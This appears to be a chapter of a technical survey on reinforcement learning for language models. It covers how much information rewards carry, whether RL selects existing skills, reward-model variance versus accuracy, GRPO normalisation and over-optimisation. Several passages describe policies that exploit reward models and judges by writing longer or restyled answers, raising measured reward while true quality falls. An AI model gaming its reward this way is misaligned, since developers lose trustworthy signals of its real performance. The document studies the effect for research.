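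Such conflicts can arise even when every example is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows this in a simple mathematical model of classification, where fitting the style of the examples shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks.

### How little a reward can convey

A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if both values are equally likely. For a model that is right 1% of the time, even a perfect checker provides 0.08 bits per rollout on average.

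Flipping rewards at random reduces this further. If the model is right half the time and the checker flips a share ε of the rewards, each reward carries

1 − H(ε) bits, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

about whether the answer is right. At 40% flips, H is 0.971, which leaves 0.029 bits. It therefore takes about 34 rollouts to supply as much information as one rollout with a correct reward. The earlier estimate that a run needs 25 times as many steps at this noise level is similar, because both quantities depend on J² when the signal is weak.

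A written answer carries much more information. The amount is its SFT loss in bits, −log₂ π(y | x), which is 5.6 bits for reply E in the toy model. A 500-token solution with an average loss of 0.5 bits per token would carry 250 bits.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report by the AI company Thinking Machines, used this contrast to predict how much of a model RL needs to change. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In one experiment, RL used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA adds 3 million parameters to Llama-3.1-8B, which should be more than enough to store that information. As predicted, training only these parameters worked as well as training all the weights.

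If 40% of the rewards were flipped and the model were right half the time, the rewards for those 320,000 rollouts would carry only about 9,300 bits of information about which answers were correct.

A reward carries little information, which helps explain why RL seldom teaches a model to recite its target answers, as Pappu and colleagues found with code. It also means that one wrong reward can do less harm than one wrong solution, which can contain a complete faulty method. But it doesn't explain how RL learns from noisy rewards, since noise reduces that information further.

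Nor does the limit say how much a model can change. Random rewards raised some models' scores, and rewarding a single keyword ruined others.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls RL's success puzzling because one reward may have to cover hundreds of thousands of tokens. This is less puzzling if RL only has to choose among abilities the model already has. Picking one of 16 abilities takes four bits. At 0.029 bits per rollout, an ideal learner could get these from about 140 rollouts, fewer than many training batches contain.

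### Selecting from what the model can already do

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RLVR works mostly by selection. They compared models before and after RL by pass@k. The RL-trained models did better with a few attempts per question, but with many attempts the original models often did better. The original models could already produce the solutions that the RL-trained models wrote. Distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's answers, did add new ways of reasoning.

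This account would explain much of the evidence on noise. A weak reward can be enough for RL to choose between methods the model already has, and even an uninformative reward can sometimes change how often the model uses each one. But some of the model's existing behaviours are bad, so RL can still reinforce a common mistake if the checker rewards it. SFT can add methods the model lacks, so it can also add errors the model would never have made.

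If RL mainly selects among methods learned in pretraining, that could also explain why it generalises well, because those methods have usually worked on many kinds of problem. If RL needs to teach something new, its advantages in noise tolerance and generalisation should both shrink.

Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model something new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the original model failed in all of 256 attempts became solvable during RL. It attributed the fall in pass@k to overtraining on problems the model could already solve. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above that of the original model.

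The evidence from newly solved problems is weaker than it sounds. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all of 256 attempts. Given another 256 attempts at such problems, the original model would solve about 23% of them without any training, so a fair comparison has to include those repeat attempts. The gain from training on the hardest group is more persuasive because it raised overall pass@256.

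*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL builds new chains of reasoning by improving the individual steps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. If errors are independent, it solves the whole problem 0.6% of the time. If RL raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the whole problem 60% of the time. The model could already do every step before RL, but it would hardly ever have produced the complete solution. Whether this counts as selection or as a new ability depends partly on how those terms are defined.

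*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were not appreciably active early in RL but became active by the end. This is some evidence against the view that RL only selects from what the model already has, although most of the features that RL strengthened were already present.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that standard RL can't reach an answer whose starting probability is exactly zero. Language models give almost every string a nonzero probability, so in practice the limit is how many rollouts a developer can run. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a compromise in which RL mostly sharpens selection on problems a model can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its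 ability.

### Learning from failed answers

GRPO, unlike SFT, also pushes down answers that score below average. These penalties come from subtracting the average score as a baseline, which doesn't change the expected gradient, so RL with them moves the model in the same direction on average as RL that only reinforces right answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether RL forgets less than SFT because it penalises wrong answers. They compared GRPO with a version of RL that reinforces right answers and ignores wrong ones, and the two behaved similarly. SimPO, which learns from fixed examples of both right and wrong answers, behaved like SFT. In this experiment, forgetting depended on whether the training answers were sampled from the current model.

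Failures may matter more for stability. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) trained models on questions they answered correctly less than 5% of the time. Without advantages, the models eventually learned the training questions, but their accuracy on test questions fell below its starting level. Using advantages reduced this drop.

Comparing answers within a group cancels any error that lowers every reward in the group equally, as in the speech experiment. In the screen-clicking experiment, penalising unrewarded guesses worked slightly better than reinforcing rewarded ones. That could be because most guesses far from a wrong label are also wrong, so penalising them is usually correct. But if the checker rejects right answers, penalties make those less likely too.

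None of this is a reason to expect that a model will apply what it learns to new rules, since a penalty can remove a shortcut only if the shortcut fails during training.

### A planning problem where theory separates the methods

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove that SFT and RL differ in a simplified planning problem. The model has to write a path from a start to a target in a network of one-way links. In the main experiments the network has 100 points, and the SFT data contain ten random paths for each of about a fifth of the connected pairs. The theory assumes that the model chooses each step using only its current position and the target.

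Under this assumption, the best SFT solution copies the frequencies in the data:

P(next = k | target t, position m) = N(t, m, k) / Σⱼ N(t, m, j)

N(t, m, k) counts how often a training path to target t goes from point m to point k. If training paths to a target go from a point to A three times and to B once, the model chooses A 75% of the time. If no training path to that target passes through the point, the data don't determine the choice, even if a valid route exists.

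Wang and colleagues call this memorising co-occurrences. SFT averages out random errors through the same matching of label shares, so in this sense memorisation and noise tolerance are compatible.

For RL, they prove that the policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1 and no KL penalty has the same loss as SFT on the correct paths that the model has just generated. The data differs because, as the model explores, it finds valid paths that the original dataset lacked, and these fill gaps in the counts. Training drives the probability of a wrong path between the training pairs towards zero. RL's advantage on new pairs depends on which paths exploration finds, and the evidence for this advantage is mainly experimental.

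RL also has a drawback in this setting. The model's paths keep getting less varied, even after it solves every training pair. A KL penalty preserves some variety but can lower accuracy.

The theorems assume an accurate checker, but the equivalence with SFT would also hold for a faulty one. The policy gradient would then train the model to imitate whatever paths the checker accepts, including invalid ones. As in the earlier calculations of repeated selection, random mistakes would tend to fade, but recurring ones could spread.

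### From noise tolerance to generalisation

The argument that RL generalises because it tolerates noise relies on three premises:

- A method that fits wrong labels memorises.
- SFT fits wrong labels and RL doesn't.
- A method that doesn't memorise generalises.

Even if fitting wrong labels is a sign of memorising, its absence doesn't show that a method hasn't memorised anything. A model could memorise its correct labels without fitting the wrong ones.

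A model that fits wrong labels has memorised them in the narrow sense that it has stored them. The argument holds only if memorisation means learning the labels instead of the rule, but the addition networks trained by Du and colleagues and by Liu and Lu learned both.

The difference between SFT and RL is a matter of degree. GRPO also learned many of the labels' errors in the speech experiment, and Zhu and Kang's model readily learned wrong keys taken from its own mistakes. In *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs*, models trained with RL on very hard questions learned those questions but got worse on the test. SFT can avoid fitting wrong labels if training stops early, and reweighting reduces the influence of the improbable ones.

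A method can also avoid memorising and still learn nothing. On the letter puzzles, Li and colleagues' reweighted loss fitted the training examples less well than ordinary SFT did, and none of the four models trained with it solved any new puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B reached 35.2% with ordinary SFT. The reweighted loss preserved the model's existing predictions, which were no use on a task it could not do at all before training. RL fails in a similar way if no rollout earns a reward, as with the English-only speech model on Hindi transcription.

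Some tasks require memorisation. A model can't work out an unfamiliar person's date of birth from a general rule, so it has to memorise the date before it can answer a differently worded question about it. On factual questions, ordinary SFT raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while the reweighted loss lowered it by 1.1. Resisting surprising labels helps when the labels are wrong, but it also keeps a model from learning facts it doesn't already know.

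## What makes a reward model good to learn from

In most of the RL experiments so far, a checker marked each answer right or wrong, and J summarised the checker's errors. A reward model gives scores on a continuous scale, so it can rank two answers correctly and still score them almost the same. A policy learns from how far apart the scores are, as well as from which answer scored higher.

### Four properties

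Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the model ranks in the right order. Accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores are.

Reward variance measures how far apart the scores are. It is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to one question:

Var(r) = E[ (r(x, y) − V)² ], with y sampled from π and V the average score

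Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers sampled from the policy. It depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because answers the policy rarely gives contribute little.

Calibration concerns whether the size of a gap matches how certain the preference is. Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a gap into a probability:

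P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If a reward model is well calibrated, people prefer the higher-scoring of two answers 75% of the time when the scores differ by 1.1. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests a related property with questions that have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model scores every right colour above every wrong one, and its scores differ less among the right colours than between right and wrong ones.

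The fourth property is resistance to exploitation, or how accurate the scores remain once a policy trains to raise them. The keyword experiments showed that a checker can make few errors at the start and still be easy to exploit.

### Two reward models for one question

Two hypothetical reward models score the six replies from the earlier toy model of 17 × 6. The narrow model ranks every right reply above every wrong one, but by only 0.01. The wide model separates most replies by a large gap but gives its top score to C, the wrong answer 96, given without explanation.

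| Reply | Share of answers | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 30% | 0.51 | 0.8 |
| B (wrong) | 25% | 0.50 | 0 |
| C (wrong) | 15% | 0.50 | 1 |
| D (right) | 10% | 0.51 | 0.8 |
| E (right) | 2% | 0.51 | 0.8 |
| F (wrong) | 18% | 0.50 | 0 |

If we sample one right and one wrong reply, the narrow model always ranks them correctly and the wide model does so 74% of the time. The reward variance is 0.00002 for the narrow model and 0.18 for the wide one.

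One average policy-gradient step of size 1, with no normalisation or KL penalty, raises the share of correct replies by 0.05 percentage points under the narrow model and by 3.2 points under the wide one. The policy therefore learns about 60 times as fast at first from the wide model, even though that model is less accurate. But training on the wide model also makes C more common, and with enough training the policy would always answer 96.

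### Why low variance slows learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that this problem is general. The first part of the argument follows from the policy gradient with the average reward as its baseline. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large the average of a product can be,

‖∇J(θ)‖ ≤ √Var(r) × √E‖∇ log π(y | x)‖²

If the reward model gives all the policy's answers nearly the same score, the gradient of the RL objective J(θ) is close to zero, and the objective is almost flat around the current policy. J here does not mean Youden's index.

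A small gradient could still grow quickly once training begins. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too. They conclude that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound holds for both the true reward and the measured one, however accurate the reward model is. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps, and its constant depends on how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters.

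The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. *MMR1* (2025) proves part of the converse, that the expected improvement from a basic policy-gradient step has a lower bound proportional to reward variance. This improvement is in the measured reward, so it helps only if the measured reward tracks the true one.

A second theorem compares two reward models for a policy that, like the toy model, has one adjustable score per output. One reward model ranks every output correctly, but its scores are so close together that learning can take arbitrarily long. The other gives a high score to one good output and ranks nearly all other pairs wrongly, yet the policy improves quickly. The theorem shows that accuracy isn't enough, but it doesn't show that errors are harmless. The inaccurate model works because the output it favours happens to be good. A reward model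 that singled out a bad output would have equally high variance and would teach the policy to give that output.

The third theorem is that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to reply E, the repeated addition, and 0 to everything else. The toy model gives E 2% of the time, so the reward variance is about 0.02. For a policy that gives E 40% of the time, the variance is 0.24, and learning starts much faster. With a reward model that favours a different correct reply, the toy model could have the higher variance and the faster start.

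### Testing variance against accuracy

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on general user requests. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preferences so that they could calculate a "true" reward for every answer.

They trained five reward models on answer pairs labelled by this true reward. The models differed in how many of their training questions came with pairs written by the policy; the rest came from a standard dataset. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by dividing the true scores by 1,000 on half of the questions.

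| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy-written pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, shrunk on half the questions | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

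The researchers scaled each model's scores to have the same overall variance across all questions and answers, so the variances in the table are roughly the share of that total found between answers to the same question. For the true reward, this share is only about a quarter. The rest is variation between questions, which the baseline removes.

Training used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each rollout with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The shrunk model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, though, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

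After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. Each correlation covers only six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but slow to learn from. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy needn't be negatively correlated with the gain in other sets of reward models.

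In four further versions of the experiment, with a smaller policy and other changes, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was only 0.26 to 0.41. The correlation with the gain in measured reward was 0.66 to 0.94, but part of that is probably automatic, because a reward model whose scores vary more between answers to the same question gives the policy more measured reward to gain. The evidence that variance speeds up training is therefore stronger than the evidence that it predicts how good the policy becomes.

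### One reward model, several policies

Razin and colleagues also used four public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters to train six policies with up to about 3 billion. The table shows the gain in true reward. The first row gives each reward model's score on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark.

| | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
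| RewardBench score | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model changes with the policy, as the third theorem predicts. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best for Llama-3.2-1B but among the weaker ones for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Some of the other differences, including all of those in the last row, are within the variation between runs.

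Accuracy looks more useful here than in the first experiment. The model with the highest RewardBench score gave the largest gain for four of the six policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and the lowest accuracy, and it came last for four of them. It produced the largest gains in measured reward, but little of that improvement appeared in the true reward.

### Does GRPO's normalisation remove the problem?

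GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which should make the overall size of the gaps irrelevant. Suppose the policy samples replies A, B, C and D. Under the narrow model, their rewards are 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, which give advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as with a perfect checker. Under the wide model, the advantages are +0.39, −1.69, +0.91 and +0.39, so GRPO reinforces the wrong reply C most. The narrow model is therefore better to learn from with GRPO and exact scores.

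Irrelevant details such as wording also affect real scores. If they shift each score at random with a standard deviation of 0.02, the narrow model ranks a right reply above a wrong one only 64% of the time. The same shifts hardly affect the wide model's rankings. Normalisation also enlarges the shifts when all four replies are right and there is nothing to learn from comparing them.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) makes the same point for groups of eight answers. If seven answers get equal rewards and one gets a reward higher by the smallest possible step, the higher-scoring answer gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35 each. The advantages are the same when one answer succeeds completely and seven fail. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in a GRPO update is inversely proportional to reward variance.

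El Mansouri and colleagues view the division more favourably, arguing that it makes gradients less variable and training more stable. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) helps explain the disagreement. It finds that normalisation does little when rewards are sparse and noise-free. With a learned reward model, whose scores were dense and noisy, removing normalisation improved both the quality and the diversity of the answers.

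Large errors cause a different problem. If the wide model gave C a score of 10 instead of 1, the four advantages would be −0.51, −0.71, +1.73 and −0.51. Training would then make the two right replies less likely. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that normalisation caps an outlier's advantage, at √3 in a group of four, but spreads the outlier's effect to every other reply in the group.

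The usual variants of GRPO don't avoid this trade-off. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes them as different ways of handling the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, so small gaps in reward again produce small updates. DAPO filters out groups whose rewards are all equal, but continuous scores are almost never exactly equal, so it would keep groups that differ only by noise.

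Razin and colleagues tested GRPO only with the public reward models, using two rollouts per question. In a group of two, normalisation keeps only which reward is higher (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026). For Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its clear lead, and all four reward models gave similar gains. For Pythia-1B, the gains still ranged from 0.067 to 0.131. The reward models with the smallest and largest gains were equally accurate on the policy's answers, at 70.0%, so neither gap size nor overall accuracy accounts for the difference. The researchers did not run the shrunk model with GRPO, which would have been a more direct test.

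### From a better reward model to a better policy

In 2024, Yanjun Chen and colleagues reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that more accurate reward models don't necessarily train better language models. Newer studies mostly agree, but also find that a reward model can be too inaccurate to use.

Lv and colleagues trained reward models to judge helpfulness in open-ended conversations and saved versions with 85%, 75% and 65% accuracy. They used each version to train Qwen-2.5-7B, then had GPT-4o compare the resulting policies on 200 questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. The policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net 4%, or eight questions, which could easily be chance. It beat the policy trained with the 65% model by a net 25%.

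If the errors were random and the two kinds of label equally common, these accuracies would correspond to J values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. By the earlier rule that the number of steps grows with 1/J², training would take about 2, 4 and 11 times as long as with perfect rewards. Runs of a fixed length could therefore give similar results at the first two accuracies and a clearly worse result at the third.

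But the less accurate models also gave less varied scores, with variances of 0.194, 0.116 and 0.067. Lv and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of accuracy and variance. Another of their results suggests that variance isn't the whole explanation. When the 65% model gave a low score, they added a small bonus for reasoning phrases in the policy's working. The bonus cut the gap from 25% to 8%, although the variance of the scores fell slightly. It may have worked by encouraging more thorough reasoning rather than by correcting the scores.

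Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests in their Python experiment with language model judges, which read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. They trained Qwen3 8B once with each judge. The scores below come from running the real tests.

| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Real unit tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3 30B judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
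| Qwen3 4B judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |

Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one was wrong more often when it predicted a pass. That fits the earlier finding that false positives can be especially harmful. However, each judge scored programs from its own policy, and a policy that writes worse programs gives its judge more chances to approve one wrongly. The smaller judge's low precision could therefore be partly a result of its policy's poor training, as well as a cause of it.

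### What benchmarks predict

Malik and colleagues built their benchmark from 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most questions, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

They first tested 113 reward models on best-of-N sampling, in which a policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one. With 16 answers per question, the reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. A strong correlation is expected in theory, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, however small the gaps between its scores.

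The benchmark predicted RL results less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, using PPO with each of 17 reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced poor results, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, as long as they matched the policy's training set-up.

Results dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different model lineage than the policy, even if the reward model had one of the top benchmark scores. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts didn't match those used in RL. Low reward variance or low accuracy on the policy's answers could explain both effects. But a shared lineage isn't always necessary, since the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models in the earlier table also improved the Pythia policies.

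Two later studies suggest that the missing factor is how easily a policy can exploit the reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RewardBench scores generally track reward model quality, but that a higher score doesn't always lead to a better policy. It suggests that the top scores are too close together to be informative and that vulnerability to exploitation matters more. In its experiments, a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to earn more reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

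*R-Align* (2026) compared two language models used as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose benchmark accuracies were similar. Each judge supervised the training of a Qwen3-8B policy under the same settings. The measured reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

### Over-optimisation

A policy is over-optimised when its measured reward is still rising but its true reward has started to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a high-quality reward model in place of human judgments. Razin and colleagues later adopted that design.

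With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A weaker penalty lets the policy shift more probability toward replies the reward model scores highly.

| Penalty weight β | Right replies, narrow model | Right replies, wide model | Average score from the wide model | Pairs the wide model ranks correctly |
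|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 42.0% | 42.0% | 0.49 | 74% |
| 1 | 42.2% | 52.7% | 0.65 | 51% |
| 0.4 | 42.6% | 57.9% | 0.80 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 43.2% | 50.3% | 0.89 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 44.5% | 27.5% | 0.94 | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 46.9% | 4.9% | 0.99 | under 0.1% |

Training with the wide model helps at first because it removes B and F, the most common wrong replies. Once they are rare, the main remaining difference is between the right replies and C, and the wide model scores C higher. The average score rises throughout, so it doesn't show when training starts to make the policy worse. Training with the narrow model never pushes the policy in the wrong direction, but the policy has barely improved by the time the wide model has done most of its harm.

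In Plesner and colleagues' run with the 4B judge, the measured reward followed this pattern, rising while performance on the real tests fell. The comparison isn't exact because the judge scored training problems, while the real tests covered different problems.

Gupta and Joshi collect other recent cases. In one, researchers rewarded whole solutions using a process reward model, which scores individual steps, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31%. In another, 43% of the gain in reward from a process reward model disappeared when researchers rephrased the policy's answers, so much of the gain had come from style. In a third, the policy learned to exploit a judge that writes out its verdict, but not a verifier that only outputs a score.

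An accurate reward model helps delay over-optimisation. Razin and colleagues found that, at the same level of true reward, policies trained with accurate reward models had usually moved less from the starting model. A policy that moves less has less opportunity to find answers that the reward model misjudges. Developers also commonly train for only a few epochs, but they need an independent measure of quality to know when to stop.

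### Measuring accuracy on the policy's current answers

The last column of the table shows why a single accuracy test isn't enough. The wide model's scores never change, but its accuracy falls from 74% to 19% by the time the policy is at its best. Training makes the policy produce more of the answers that the wide model overrates, so these answers make up more of the pairs the wide model has to rank. A benchmark with a fixed set of answers would still give an accuracy of 74%.

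Razin and colleagues' five learned reward models show a similar mismatch before RL begins. The one trained only on the dataset's pairs was the most accurate of the five on the dataset's answers (76.2%) but the least accurate on the policy's own (58.7%). The researchers found that policies learned poorly from reward models of this kind, which also tended to cause over-optimisation. Training entirely on the policy's answers raised accuracy on those answers to 66.0% but lowered it on the dataset's by 13 points.

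Accuracy also changes with the strength of the model that writes the answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, used without reference answers, that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are more plausible. It also rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. They also cite a process reward model, trained before RL began, that became less accurate as RL went on. Tests on a fixed set of answers may therefore understate how often a policy produces wrong answers that exploit a verifier, though Gupta and Joshi note that no one had measured this directly during RL.

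A developer could periodically sample new answers from the policy, have people or a trusted checker label them, and calculate the reward model's accuracy and variance on that sample. Retraining the reward model on the new labels would also address the mismatch, but the reward function would then change while the policy is training.

### When a coarse reward teaches better

A vague reward can teach better than a precise one if it separates the answers that the policy currently gives. Suppose a checker for 17 × 6 rewards any answer between 100 and 120. It accepts the right replies and B, which gives 112, but none of the replies in F. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the policy gives almost only rewarded replies, and 63% of them are right. The narrow model ranks every right reply above every wrong one, but with the same penalty only 44.5% of the policy's replies are right.

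The coarse checker then stops being useful, because it rewards 102 and 112 equally. Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic models reached the same kind of plateau. At that point a more precise reward is better, as long as the small differences in reward between answers are larger than the noise.

Razin and colleagues' comparison of learned reward models with the true reward fits this sequence. The learned models were trained on which of two answers was better, but not how much better. Their scores for the policy's answers were more widely spread than those of the detailed true reward, and the policy learned faster from at least one of them for the first couple of epochs. The true reward was safer to use for longer training.

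Developers can also change the questions or the scoring criteria so that a vague reward stays informative. For tasks that a judge scores against a rubric (a written list of criteria), *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) adapts prompts to the current policy so that the policy's answers earn different scores. It also describes DR Tulu, a system that revises the rubric as the policy improves. Both approaches aim to increase the variance in scores, which helps only if the new differences reflect quality. A rubric that scores "red" far above "green" as a colour of the rainbow also produces high variance, but it teaches the policy an arbitrary preference.
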